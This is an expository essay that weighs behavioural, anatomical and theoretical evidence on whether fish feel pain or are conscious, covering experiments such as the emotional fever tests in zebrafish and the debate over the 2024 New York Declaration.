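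Key's objection to the morphine evidence can be tested. He relied on the finding that morphine stopped working in rats when surgeons disconnected the forebrain. Researchers could give acid and morphine to trout without a telencephalon to see whether morphine also stops working in fish.

Some evidence suggests that the brain regulates these reactions. *Stress-Induced Antinociception in Fish Reversed by Naloxone* reports that fish reacted less to a harmful stimulus after five minutes of restraint, and that naloxone, which blocks opioids, reversed the effect. Fish therefore seem to produce their own painkillers under stress, as mammals do. Rey Planellas and colleagues also cite experiments by Wolkers and colleagues that suggest Dm is involved. If the pallium can turn the reactions up or down, they are not fixed spinal reflexes. But, as with the rat's cortex, this does not show that the pallium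 produces pain.

### Fish that carry on after an injury

Key expects that fish would protect an injured body part while it heals if they felt pain. Yet fish that have lost part or all of the tail fin can swim continuously against a current. Fish with fin rot, a bacterial disease that eats away the fins, also swim and feed normally. Rose and colleagues add that many fish feed and behave normally soon after surgery.

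These observations are good evidence that not every injury gives a fish lasting pain, but much weaker evidence that fish never feel pain. A fish in a current has to swim or be swept away, so it might keep swimming even if it were in pain. Rose and colleagues point out that soldiers and athletes sometimes report no pain from severe injuries, and that fighting elephant seals may show no reaction to their wounds. They use these examples to argue that behaviour is a poor guide to pain. If so, a fish's normal behaviour after an injury is also weak evidence that it feels no pain.

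Stress hormones do not show whether fish feel pain either, because cortisol is a poor measure of pain in fish. Key argues that if cortisol reflected a fish's discomfort, it should rise as the stimulus gets worse, but often it does not. Exposing fish to several stressors at once can even lower it. Key cites a 2010 study by Roques and colleagues, who clipped the tail fins of carp and Nile tilapia. The clipping changed the tilapia's behaviour, but cortisol did not distinguish clipping from handling alone.

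### Trading food against shocks

Better evidence against fixed reflexes comes from situations where a fish has to give something up. In 2008 Millsopp and Laming trained goldfish to feed in one part of a tank and then gave them electric shocks there. As the shocks grew stronger, the fish made fewer attempts to feed and spent less time in the area. The longer the fish had gone without food, the more willing they were to return. Millsopp and Laming suggested that "some sort of conscious decision making" might be taking place.

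The effect of hunger rules out a reflex that depends only on the shock, but it does not require a conscious decision. Hunger could push the fish towards the food while the shocks push it away, and the stronger influence could determine what the fish does. Rey Planellas and colleagues report that the presence of other fish and familiarity with the surroundings can also alter responses to harmful events. This makes the behaviour more flexible, but the strongest of several influences could still determine the response without a conscious decision.

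Sneddon described a different kind of trade-off in 2012. Zebrafish could choose between a barren chamber and one enriched with features such as gravel and plants. They normally preferred the enriched chamber, and still did after an injection of acid. But when the water in the barren chamber contained lidocaine, the injured fish spent more time there. Fish injected with salt water stayed in the enriched chamber, so the lidocaine was not attractive in itself.

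This result is more informative than finding that a painkiller reduces rubbing, because the fish apparently gave up something they liked in exchange for relief. But they might have ended up in the barren chamber without seeking relief. If the acid made them restless, they might have kept swimming between the chambers until the lidocaine stopped the irritation, then settled there. Woodlice gather in damp places in a similar way, by moving more when the air is dry. To rule this out, researchers could remove the lidocaine and test whether injured fish return to the place where they previously found relief. That would require memory, although memory need not involve feeling.

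### Could a fish do all this without feeling anything?

None of these results fits a fixed reaction to injury, but each could, in principle, come from a process that involves no feeling.

| Result | Why a fixed reflex is not enough | A possible process without feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Acid stops trout from avoiding a new object | An injury in one place changes the reaction to something else | Signals from the lips use up limited processing capacity |
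| Hungry goldfish return to food despite shocks | The same shock has different effects | Hunger and avoidance compete |
| Injured zebrafish spend time in a barren chamber with lidocaine | The fish leave a chamber they normally prefer | Irritation keeps them moving until it stops |

Harmful stimuli can change later behaviour without the brain's involvement. Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which a spinal cord disconnected from the brain learned a response to such stimuli. This learning is much simpler than finding relief in another chamber, but it casts doubt, as a general rule, on what Sneddon and colleagues argue, that animals would not learn to avoid danger in the long term without the unpleasantness of pain.

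The biologist Shelley Adamo compares fish with machines that people could program to respond as if in pain. Sneddon and colleagues reply that such a machine only copies what its designers know about pain, whereas the responses of fish evolved. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that fish merely imitate pain, but it does not show that the responses could have evolved only if fish felt pain.

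The human evidence gives some reason to take the relief experiment more seriously than the others. People can react to harm and learn simple associations without awareness, but it is hard to find cases in which someone gives up something they want to relieve a pain they don't feel. If other laboratories reproduce the zebrafish result with a test of memory, it would be among the better behavioural evidence for pain in fish. In their 2026 review, Rey Planellas and colleagues accept that the evidence points towards pain, but acknowledge that "very few studies have been replicated across species or other contexts".

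### Do stressed zebrafish seek warmth?

Researchers have also looked for emotions that outlast the event that caused them. One proposed sign is "emotional fever", a temporary rise in body temperature after stress. Mammals and birds produce the extra heat themselves, while lizards and fish have to move somewhere warmer. The physiologist Michel Cabanac found emotional fever in mammals, birds and reptiles, but not in goldfish or toads. He and his colleagues concluded that consciousness had evolved only in the lineage that includes mammals, birds and reptiles.

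Rey, Huntingford and colleagues (2015), in *Fish can show emotional fever*, thought the goldfish test might have been unfair because it offered only two temperatures, 34°C and 37°C, both warmer than goldfish prefer. They gave zebrafish a tank with six connected chambers, ranging from about 18°C to 35°C. They confined three groups of about 12 fish in a net in the third chamber, at 27°C, for 15 minutes, and left three other groups alone. Cameras then recorded the fish's locations for 30 seconds every half-hour.

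For the first four hours, the netted fish spent more time in water above 28°C than the others did. Rey and colleagues estimate that this raised their body temperature by 2 to 4°C. After eight hours, their distribution had returned to normal.

Key, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2017), in *Problems with equating thermal preference with ‘emotional fever’ and sentience*, calculated that the two warmest chambers held only about two more fish than in the control groups, and did not consider the difference statistically significant. They also suggested that the fish were avoiding the chamber where they had been netted, or reacting to alarm chemicals that the stressed fish had released there. Nobody had tracked individual fish, so it was unclear whether any had stayed in warm water long enough for a lasting change in body temperature.

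Rey, Huntingford and colleagues (2017) gave the actual counts in their reply, *Stress induced hyperthermia in zebrafish*. The two warmest chambers typically held 4.5 fish in the netted groups and 2 in the controls, so the two sides largely agree about the size of the effect. The reply also gave two good reasons to doubt that the netted fish were only avoiding the net. They often swam back into the third chamber, and they moved mainly towards the warmer end of the tank, whereas avoidance alone should have sent them in both directions.

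The statistics are less convincing. Rey and colleagues ran one test that treated each group as a single unit, which is sensible because fish in a group influence one another. But with only three netted groups and three control groups, even a complete separation between the two would happen by chance one time in ten. The result therefore depends on their more complicated main analysis and on whether other researchers can reproduce it.

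Jones, Mendo and colleagues (2018), in *No experimental evidence of stress-induced hyperthermia in zebrafish (Danio rerio)*, tried to do so in two experiments. In the first, they built a similar tank and netted 16 groups of 12 fish. Half of the groups could choose from a range of temperatures, and the other half had nearly the same temperature throughout. The fish spread out similarly in both conditions, and most stayed in the chamber where the researchers had released them. This counts against emotional fever and against the idea that the fish were avoiding that chamber.

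In the second experiment, groups of three fish could move more freely between areas at 24.5°C, 26.5°C and 29°C. The netted fish used the warmest area less than undisturbed fish for the first 45 minutes, and about as much after that. Jones and colleagues suggest that the stress may have disrupted the fish's navigation, or that exhausted fish prefer cooler water.

Neither experiment exactly repeated the original. The first had no unstressed group and lasted two hours after the netting instead of eight. The second had no water as warm as the original's 32°C and 35°C chambers. Even so, emotional fever in zebrafish now looks doubtful.

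The result would be weak evidence about consciousness even if it were secure. Rey Planellas (2017), in *The emotional brain of fish*, suggests that the response depends on the preoptic area, a region that also helps to produce fever during an infection. An animal could therefore seek warmth without feeling anxious. Rey and colleagues say in their reply that the link Cabanac makes between emotional fever and consciousness is "obscure", and that their experiment only removes one argument against consciousness in fish. If the effect is not real, that argument applies again, but it is only as strong as the link Cabanac makes.

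### Optimistic and pessimistic choices

Judgement-bias tests are a more direct way to look for moods. An animal first learns that one signal means a reward and another means no reward or something unpleasant. Researchers then present a signal halfway between the two. They call the animal "optimistic" if it responds as it would to the good signal and "pessimistic" if it responds as it would to the bad one. The idea comes partly from the finding that anxious or depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous information more negatively.

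In 2019 Chloé Laubu and colleagues tested female convict cichlids, which form lasting pairs. The fish learned which of two kinds of box gave access to food, and then faced an ambiguous box, intermediate between the two. Females paired with a male they had not preferred became slower to investigate the ambiguous box, while those paired with their preferred male did not. In 2021 Felipe Espigares and colleagues developed a test for zebrafish and found that fish without a working gene for telomerase, an enzyme that protects the ends of chromosomes, were more pessimistic than normal fish.

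A fixed reflex cannot explain why fish with different partners respond differently to the same ambiguous signal. Slowness or poor health might explain it, so researchers need to check that the fish still respond normally to familiar signals. If the fish do, they seem to differ in what they expect from an uncertain situation.

After a run of bad outcomes, an animal could lower its estimate of the chance of a reward without feeling low, and the lower estimate would still be useful. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues found a similar bias in honeybees. Bees that had been shaken to simulate a predator attacking the hive were more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as a sign of something bitter. Anyone who takes judgement bias as sufficient evidence of a felt mood in cichlids should therefore accept it as sufficient evidence in bees.

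## Can evidence of this kind settle whether fish have experiences?

Researchers know that low mood goes with pessimistic choices in humans because people can say how they feel. Nobody can check whether the same link holds in a cichlid or a honeybee. The anatomical evidence has the same limitation. Sensory maps, feedback and sustained activity are possible neural correlates of consciousness, meaning brain structures or activity that go with experience in humans. Finding one in a fish is evidence of experience only if there is reason to think it goes with experience in fish too.

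### Woodruff's argument from analogy

Woodruff calls his case an extended argument from analogy. In humans, certain brain features and kinds of behaviour accompany experience. Teleosts have similar brain features and behave in similar ways. Woodruff concludes that the best explanation of these similarities is that teleosts have experiences too.

The number of similarities matters less than their relevance. Fish and people both have kidneys, but this does not make fish any more likely to be conscious. So Woodruff needs reasons to think that the features he chose are related to experience, and those reasons come from studies of people.

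The inference also depends on how good the alternative explanations are. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents the issue as a conversation between a believer, a sceptic and a moderate. The moderate points out that we already use this kind of inference about other people. Other people might talk about pain and joy while feeling nothing, but that would leave an unexplained gulf between oneself and everyone else. The moderate thinks the same reasoning applies to a dog that seems excited as it chases a ball.

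The reasoning is weaker for fish than for other people. Humans and teleosts are only distantly related, and their brains differ in ways that might matter to experience, so it would be less surprising if a fish lacked experiences than if another person did.

Birch's sceptic wants a stricter standard, which the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel proposed. A scientific explanation should cite only causes that scientists have independent reason to believe in and know can produce the effect. Darwin met this standard by showing what selective breeding could do before using selection to explain the origin of species. The sceptic thinks experience fails the standard, partly because some philosophers hold that experience has no effect on behaviour. The moderate replies that people know from their own case that experience affects what they do, as when someone goes back to a museum because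 they enjoyed the last visit. This is a good reason to think that experience influences human choices, but it doesn't show that a fish must have enjoyed its food to return to a feeding place.

### Limited functionalism

Functionalists define mental states by what they do, not by what they are made of. Woodruff adopts a "limited functionalism", in which different brain structures can support sentience but an animal needs some minimum amount of neural tissue and complexity of circuitry. Nobody yet knows what that minimum is. This position lets him accept that the fish pallium is not a neocortex and still compare the two. He excludes bacteria because fairly simple molecular interactions explain how they respond to their surroundings. He allows that a sufficiently complex electronic circuit could in principle be sentient.

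It is hard to know where the minimum lies. Browning and Birch illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Matthias Michel. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, backs away from acid and swims off in another direction. Almost everyone would say that it feels no pain, because it has no nervous system, but they then have to explain why lacking a nervous system rules out pain when lacking a neocortex does not. Woodruff can answer that a fish brain has far more of the relevant kinds of connection than a single cell does. That makes fish better candidates than paramecia, but it does not show that fish are above the minimum.

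In *Fish sentience*, Burgos (2017) doubts that any single structure is necessary for sentience, even in humans. He suggests using the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. A short circuit can start a fire if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler. The short circuit is an essential part of that combination, but a candle could start a fire as part of a different one. Similarly, the cortex might be an essential part of what produces human experience, while the tectum and pallium might be essential parts of a different combination in fish.

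Burgos's suggestion is compatible with evidence that particular brain structures handle particular kinds of information, though Woodruff finds the two hard to reconcile. Dl could be essential to map-like memory in a goldfish even if a different structure does the same job in another animal. The suggestion also weakens Key's argument, because showing that people need a cortex would identify only part of the human combination. Burgos concludes that fish sentience and its opposite are both hypotheses worth pursuing, but that neither is yet worth accepting.

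### Does explaining behaviour leave anything for experience to do?

Neuroscientists can now explain some behaviour of barn owls and weakly electric fish in terms of neurons, without mentioning experience. Gutfreund thinks they will eventually explain attention and decisions in the same way. According to Woodruff, Gutfreund infers that the more we know about the neural basis of a species' behaviour, the less likely the species is to be conscious. Gutfreund calls this the "neuroethological paradox of animal consciousness", after neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour.

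A complete neural explanation of a fish's behaviour would not by itself show that the fish has no experiences, because the same reasoning would apply to people. If neuroscientists explained every step between an injury and a cry of pain, the injured person would have no reason to conclude that it hadn't hurt. The pain might be identical to some of the brain activity in the explanation, or that activity might produce it.

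A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If neurons fully explain what a fish does, its behaviour gives us no reason to infer experience unless we already think that processing of this kind involves experience. As with the tectum's maps, Gutfreund thinks we make that connection only because we are conscious ourselves. He accepts that an animal that resembles us in brain and behaviour probably feels somewhat as we do. But this doesn't tell us how close the resemblance has to be, and fish differ from us in many ways.

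Woodruff himself uses similar reasoning when he argues that bacteria are not sentient, on the grounds that molecular interactions explain their behaviour. He could appeal to how simple those interactions are, but he would then have to explain why a complicated mechanism is more likely to involve feeling than a simple one.

Woodruff's main reply is that neuroscience has made progress with human consciousness. Brain scans help doctors tell patients in a vegetative state from those who are minimally conscious, and theories of consciousness have guided how doctors interpret the scans. He argues that this work would be futile if neuroscience had no answers. This is a good reply to the claim that neuroscientists have learned nothing, but researchers can't check their conclusions about fish the way doctors can check theirs about patients. Doctors can compare a patient's scan with scans of people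 who can report their experiences, and some patients recover enough to describe what they remember.

### What the main theories would require of a fish

Gamez (2018), in *Fish consciousness*, recommends suspending judgement until there are mathematical theories that reliably connect states of consciousness with states of the physical world. Researchers could then apply such a theory to a fish instead of looking for resemblances to humans. They now have several competing theories, with different criteria for whether a fish is conscious.

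| Theory | What a fish would need | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| Midbrain | A tectum and connected regions that bring together targets, actions and needs | Fish have the main structures, but critics doubt that these are enough |
| Global workspace | A network that selects a little information and makes it available across the brain | The wiring may allow it, but nobody has shown ignition |
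| Recurrent processing | Feedback within sensory areas that alters their response to a stimulus | Many connections run both ways, but their role in perception is unknown |
| Higher-order | A way for the brain to represent its own perceptual states | There is little direct evidence |
| Integrated information | A network whose parts affect one another so much that the whole is more than the sum of its parts | Loops make some integration likely, but nobody can calculate it for a whole fish brain |

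Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is the best-known attempt at a mathematical theory of consciousness. It identifies consciousness with a quantity called phi, which measures how far the causal effects of a whole system go beyond those of its separate parts. Two brains could produce the same behaviour and have very different values of phi, so if the theory were right, no behavioural test could settle whether fish have experiences. Phi would also take impossibly long to calculate for a system with more than a few parts.

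Higher-order theories differ in how much they require for consciousness. If an animal has to think about its own mind to be conscious, fish probably aren't. In a version that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau defends, the brain only has to judge automatically whether a sensory signal reflects the outside world or is just noise or imagination. A fish's brain might well be able to do that.

Even a correct theory might not give a clear answer about fish. Browning and Birch discuss Stanislas Dehaene's workspace theory as an example. Dehaene wrote in 2014 that he would not be surprised if many fish had evolved a similar workspace, but the human workspace depends on the neocortex, so a fish's could not be exactly the same. The theory does not specify how similar a workspace has to be for an animal to be conscious, and experiments on people can't settle this. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes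 that there is no fact of the matter about whether such animals are conscious, but Browning and Birch conclude that researchers need methods that do not depend on any one theory.

The conclusion therefore depends largely on which theory of consciousness one accepts. Someone who accepts the midbrain theory has good reason to think that most vertebrates are conscious, while someone who accepts a demanding higher-order theory may doubt that even some mammals are. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Grimaldi and Lau object that Woodruff lacks good neurobiological grounds for fish sentience because scientists disagree about the mechanisms even in humans. They add that the points on which scientists do agree don't support Woodruff.

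Direct tests have not yet settled which theory of consciousness is right. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published tests of the workspace and integrated information theories in 256 people. Some results fitted each theory's predictions, but others contradicted important parts of both. Gamez's advice to wait could therefore mean a long wait. But people can suspend judgement about whether fish are conscious and still think that some evidence makes it more or less likely.

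### Access without experience

Husband thinks Woodruff's evidence, such as the experiments on attention, is more about access consciousness than sentience. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich considered the same objection in a 2017 commentary and called it serious, but not decisive. She thought it serious because most people think an animal's moral standing depends on phenomenal consciousness, not on access alone. A fish that had only access would be what philosophers call a zombie, a creature that uses information as a conscious animal does but feels nothing.

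Woodruff replies by rejecting Block's division between phenomenal and access consciousness. He cites people's reports in Sperling's letter experiment, and later experiments in which attention affected how much of a similar display people could access.

At most, Sperling's experiment shows that whatever people experience is also accessible to them. Woodruff's argument about fish depends on the converse, that an animal experiences whatever is accessible to it. The experiment could not show this, because everyone in it was conscious of the display. Woodruff needs a separate reason to think that a brain could not make information widely available without experience.

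Blindsight shows that information can guide a good deal of behaviour without any reported experience. Birch describes a man who reported being blind across his whole visual field, yet walked down a long corridor and steered around obstacles. Lau (*Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, The Transmitter, 2024) adds that people with blindsight can learn to react to threats in the part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Decapitated insects also show some signs of learning.

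These cases show that avoiding obstacles and learning about threats are not reliable signs of experience, but they don't show that fish could do everything they do without it. People with blindsight have only limited access to information about what they don't consciously see, and rarely use it unless prompted. A fish that kept information in mind, combined it with other information and used it for several purposes would be doing more than blindsight has been shown to allow.

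### How much should a result change our minds?

A result is strong evidence of consciousness only if it would be much less likely in an unconscious animal than in a conscious one. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 fish species are conscious (all the numbers in this example are invented). Before learning anything else about a species, we should think it has a 30% chance of being conscious. The table shows how two results would change that estimate.

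| Result (invented numbers) | Conscious species that show it | Unconscious species that show it | Chance that a species showing it is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids a place where it received a shock | 270 of 300 (90%) | 560 of 700 (80%) | 270 of 830, or about 33% |
| Passes a test that is hard to pass without awareness | 180 of 300 (60%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 180 of 250, or 72% |

Most conscious species and most unconscious ones avoid the shock, so avoiding it raises the estimate by only about three percentage points. The second test is more informative, even though many conscious species fail it.

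Ten independent results, each as weak as the first, would together raise the estimate from 30% to about 58%. But if one unconscious ability, such as being good at learning, produced all ten, the last nine would add very little to the first.

Researchers cannot measure how often unconscious fish avoid shocks without first knowing which fish are unconscious. The nearest substitute is to compare what people can do with and without awareness of a stimulus.

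### Separating conscious from unconscious perception

Browning and Birch recommend making this comparison within a single animal. They draw on Birch's "facilitation hypothesis", the idea that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a group of abilities easier than unconscious perception does. In people, the group may include trace conditioning, learning which actions bring a reward, and quickly changing a choice when the rewarded and unrewarded signals swap. The hypothesis does not require awareness for these abilities, so it could be consistent with the finding that sleeping people show trace conditioning.

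One such ability would be weak evidence, as Browning and Birch accept. Honeybees, for example, can learn to connect a smell with a reward that comes after a gap, but this alone does not make a strong case that they are conscious. The evidence would be stronger if several abilities appeared and disappeared together, depending on how the animal had perceived the stimulus. Any brain process that made all of them easier would then be a good candidate for the basis of conscious perception in that species.

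The cue experiment with monkeys used backward masking, in which a second image follows so soon after the first that people do not consciously see the first. A fuller version for archerfish could work as follows:

1. Briefly show a shape on one side of a screen, then cover it with a patterned mask. Vary the delay before the mask appears, using delays that suit the speed of the fish's vision.
2. Check that the shape has some effect even when the delay is very short. It might, for example, make the fish quicker to hit a target on the same side.
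3. Test whether the fish can use the same shapes in harder ways. It could learn that the target always appears on the opposite side, that a shape predicts food after a pause, or that the rewarded shape has changed.
4. Find out whether the harder abilities all appear at about the same delay, while the simple effect is present at shorter ones.
5. Give people the same tasks and ask them what they saw.

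If the fish showed the same pattern as the people, it would seem to have two ways of processing what it sees, one of which resembles conscious vision in humans. If the harder abilities did not appear at any delay, the fish would resemble a person who never became aware of the shapes. If the simple effect and the harder abilities disappeared together, the experiment would provide little evidence either way.

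The main problem is that a longer delay also gives the brain a stronger signal, which could make any difficult task easier whether or not the fish is conscious. The opposite-side task partly avoids this, because a stronger signal should make the cue more misleading unless the fish can also use the rule. Researchers could also compare two delays at which the fish is equally good at telling the shapes apart. In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham did this with people, who identified masked shapes equally well at both delays but reported seeing them more often at one. If a fish did better on the harder tasks at one of two matched delays, signal strength would be a less likely explanation.

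The result would be much harder to explain away than learning or attention alone, because it would match a difference that goes with awareness in people. A critic could still say that the fish has two ways of processing images and that neither involves experience.

Evidence that fish see consciously would reveal little about pain, because a fish might consciously see a shape and still not suffer from an injury. Browning and Birch point out that researchers have no equivalent of masking for feelings, so they cannot produce conscious and unconscious versions of the same distress in a person or a fish.

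### Two standards of proof

Scientists also disagree about how much evidence is enough. In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes* (2024), Diggles, Arlinghaus and 18 colleagues, including Rose, Key and Derbyshire, give ten reasons for doubt. They appeal to the sociologist Robert Merton's principle that scientists should systematically question claims, and they want a "high scientific evidential bar" for any measure of welfare that a law requires people to use. They say they support animal welfare but worry that laws without strong evidence could have unintended consequences, including for the food supply.

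*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) sets a lower threshold for action. Its signatories find "strong scientific support" for consciousness in non-human mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates, including fish, and in many invertebrates. They consider it irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect an animal. The evidence the organisers cite for fish includes the mirror tests of cleaner wrasse and a 2023 study in which zebrafish kept investigating new objects without any reward.

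Someone who thought there was a one in five chance that fish are conscious could agree both with Diggles and colleagues that nobody has shown it and with the signatories that the chance is too large to ignore. The two sides disagree mostly about which mistake would be worse. Browning and Birch argue that failing to protect animals that can suffer is usually worse than protecting animals that can't. In 2018 Sneddon and colleagues argued that accepting fish sentience would not harm the industries that rely on fish, whereas Diggles and colleagues expect that laws made without strong evidence could be costly.

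Some supporters of precaution also want a minimum amount of evidence. In 2017 Birch proposed that one credible sign of sentience should be enough to justify protection. Woodruff and others wanted at least two, obtained independently. Gutfreund thinks people should treat animals with compassion regardless of experimental results. Woodruff considers this naive, after spending most of four decades watching efforts to improve the treatment of laboratory animals in the United States. Browning and Birch add that caution can guide policy but cannot settle the scientific question.

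Both standards have weaknesses. To validate a measure of feeling in the usual way, researchers would need animals they already knew to have feelings. If Diggles and colleagues want that kind of proof, no fish or dog could pass at present, however it behaved. The Declaration gives no figure for a "realistic possibility", so two signatories could have very different probabilities in mind.

Kristin Andrews, one of the organisers, explains in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that they chose a declaration over a review article to show broad agreement. According to Birch, another organiser, the declaration had 536 signatories by January 2025. The organisers invited people to sign if they agreed, so the total does not show what proportion of experts share the view.

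### The replies since 2024

*The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Ben-Yami, 2024), the first reply, appeared two days after the New York Declaration. Ben-Yami argues that the signatories rely on a confused idea of consciousness inherited from Descartes, who placed colours and sounds in the mind. Without that idea, Ben-Yami thinks, the declaration says only that animals have sensations and can see and hear, which is obvious. But "see" can mean either responding to light or having a visual experience. People with blindsight respond to light while denying that they have a visual experience, so the question of whether fish have experiences remains.

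Lau objects that the Declaration's organisers set out to show phenomenal consciousness but mostly cite flexible behaviour, which can occur without it. Birch told Lau that the two might be the same thing, or closely related. That is possible, but the evidence is supposed to show it. Lau fears that claiming too much will damage the reputation of consciousness science, and mentions reports that statements about fish sentience have made research harder to fund.

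In his January 2025 dialogue, Birch defends a middle position. He draws on the philosopher William James, who wrote that people must balance the risk of believing something false against the risk of missing an important truth. The dialogue's sceptic accepts that welfare policy should err on the side of caution. Its moderate replies that anyone who wants sensible precautions should also want research on animal consciousness, even if it produces only tentative evidence.

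Gygax, Gansel and Hillmann (2025), in *What Fish ‘Want’ and ‘Like’*, reply to Diggles and colleagues. They agree that behaviour that looks emotional does not prove sentience, because simpler mechanisms might explain it. But they think evidence can build up if a species responds as a sentient animal would in several contexts, including emotional situations, cognitive tasks and decisions. They are right that evidence short of proof can count, but how much it counts depends on whether one unconscious process could explain the responses in all these contexts.
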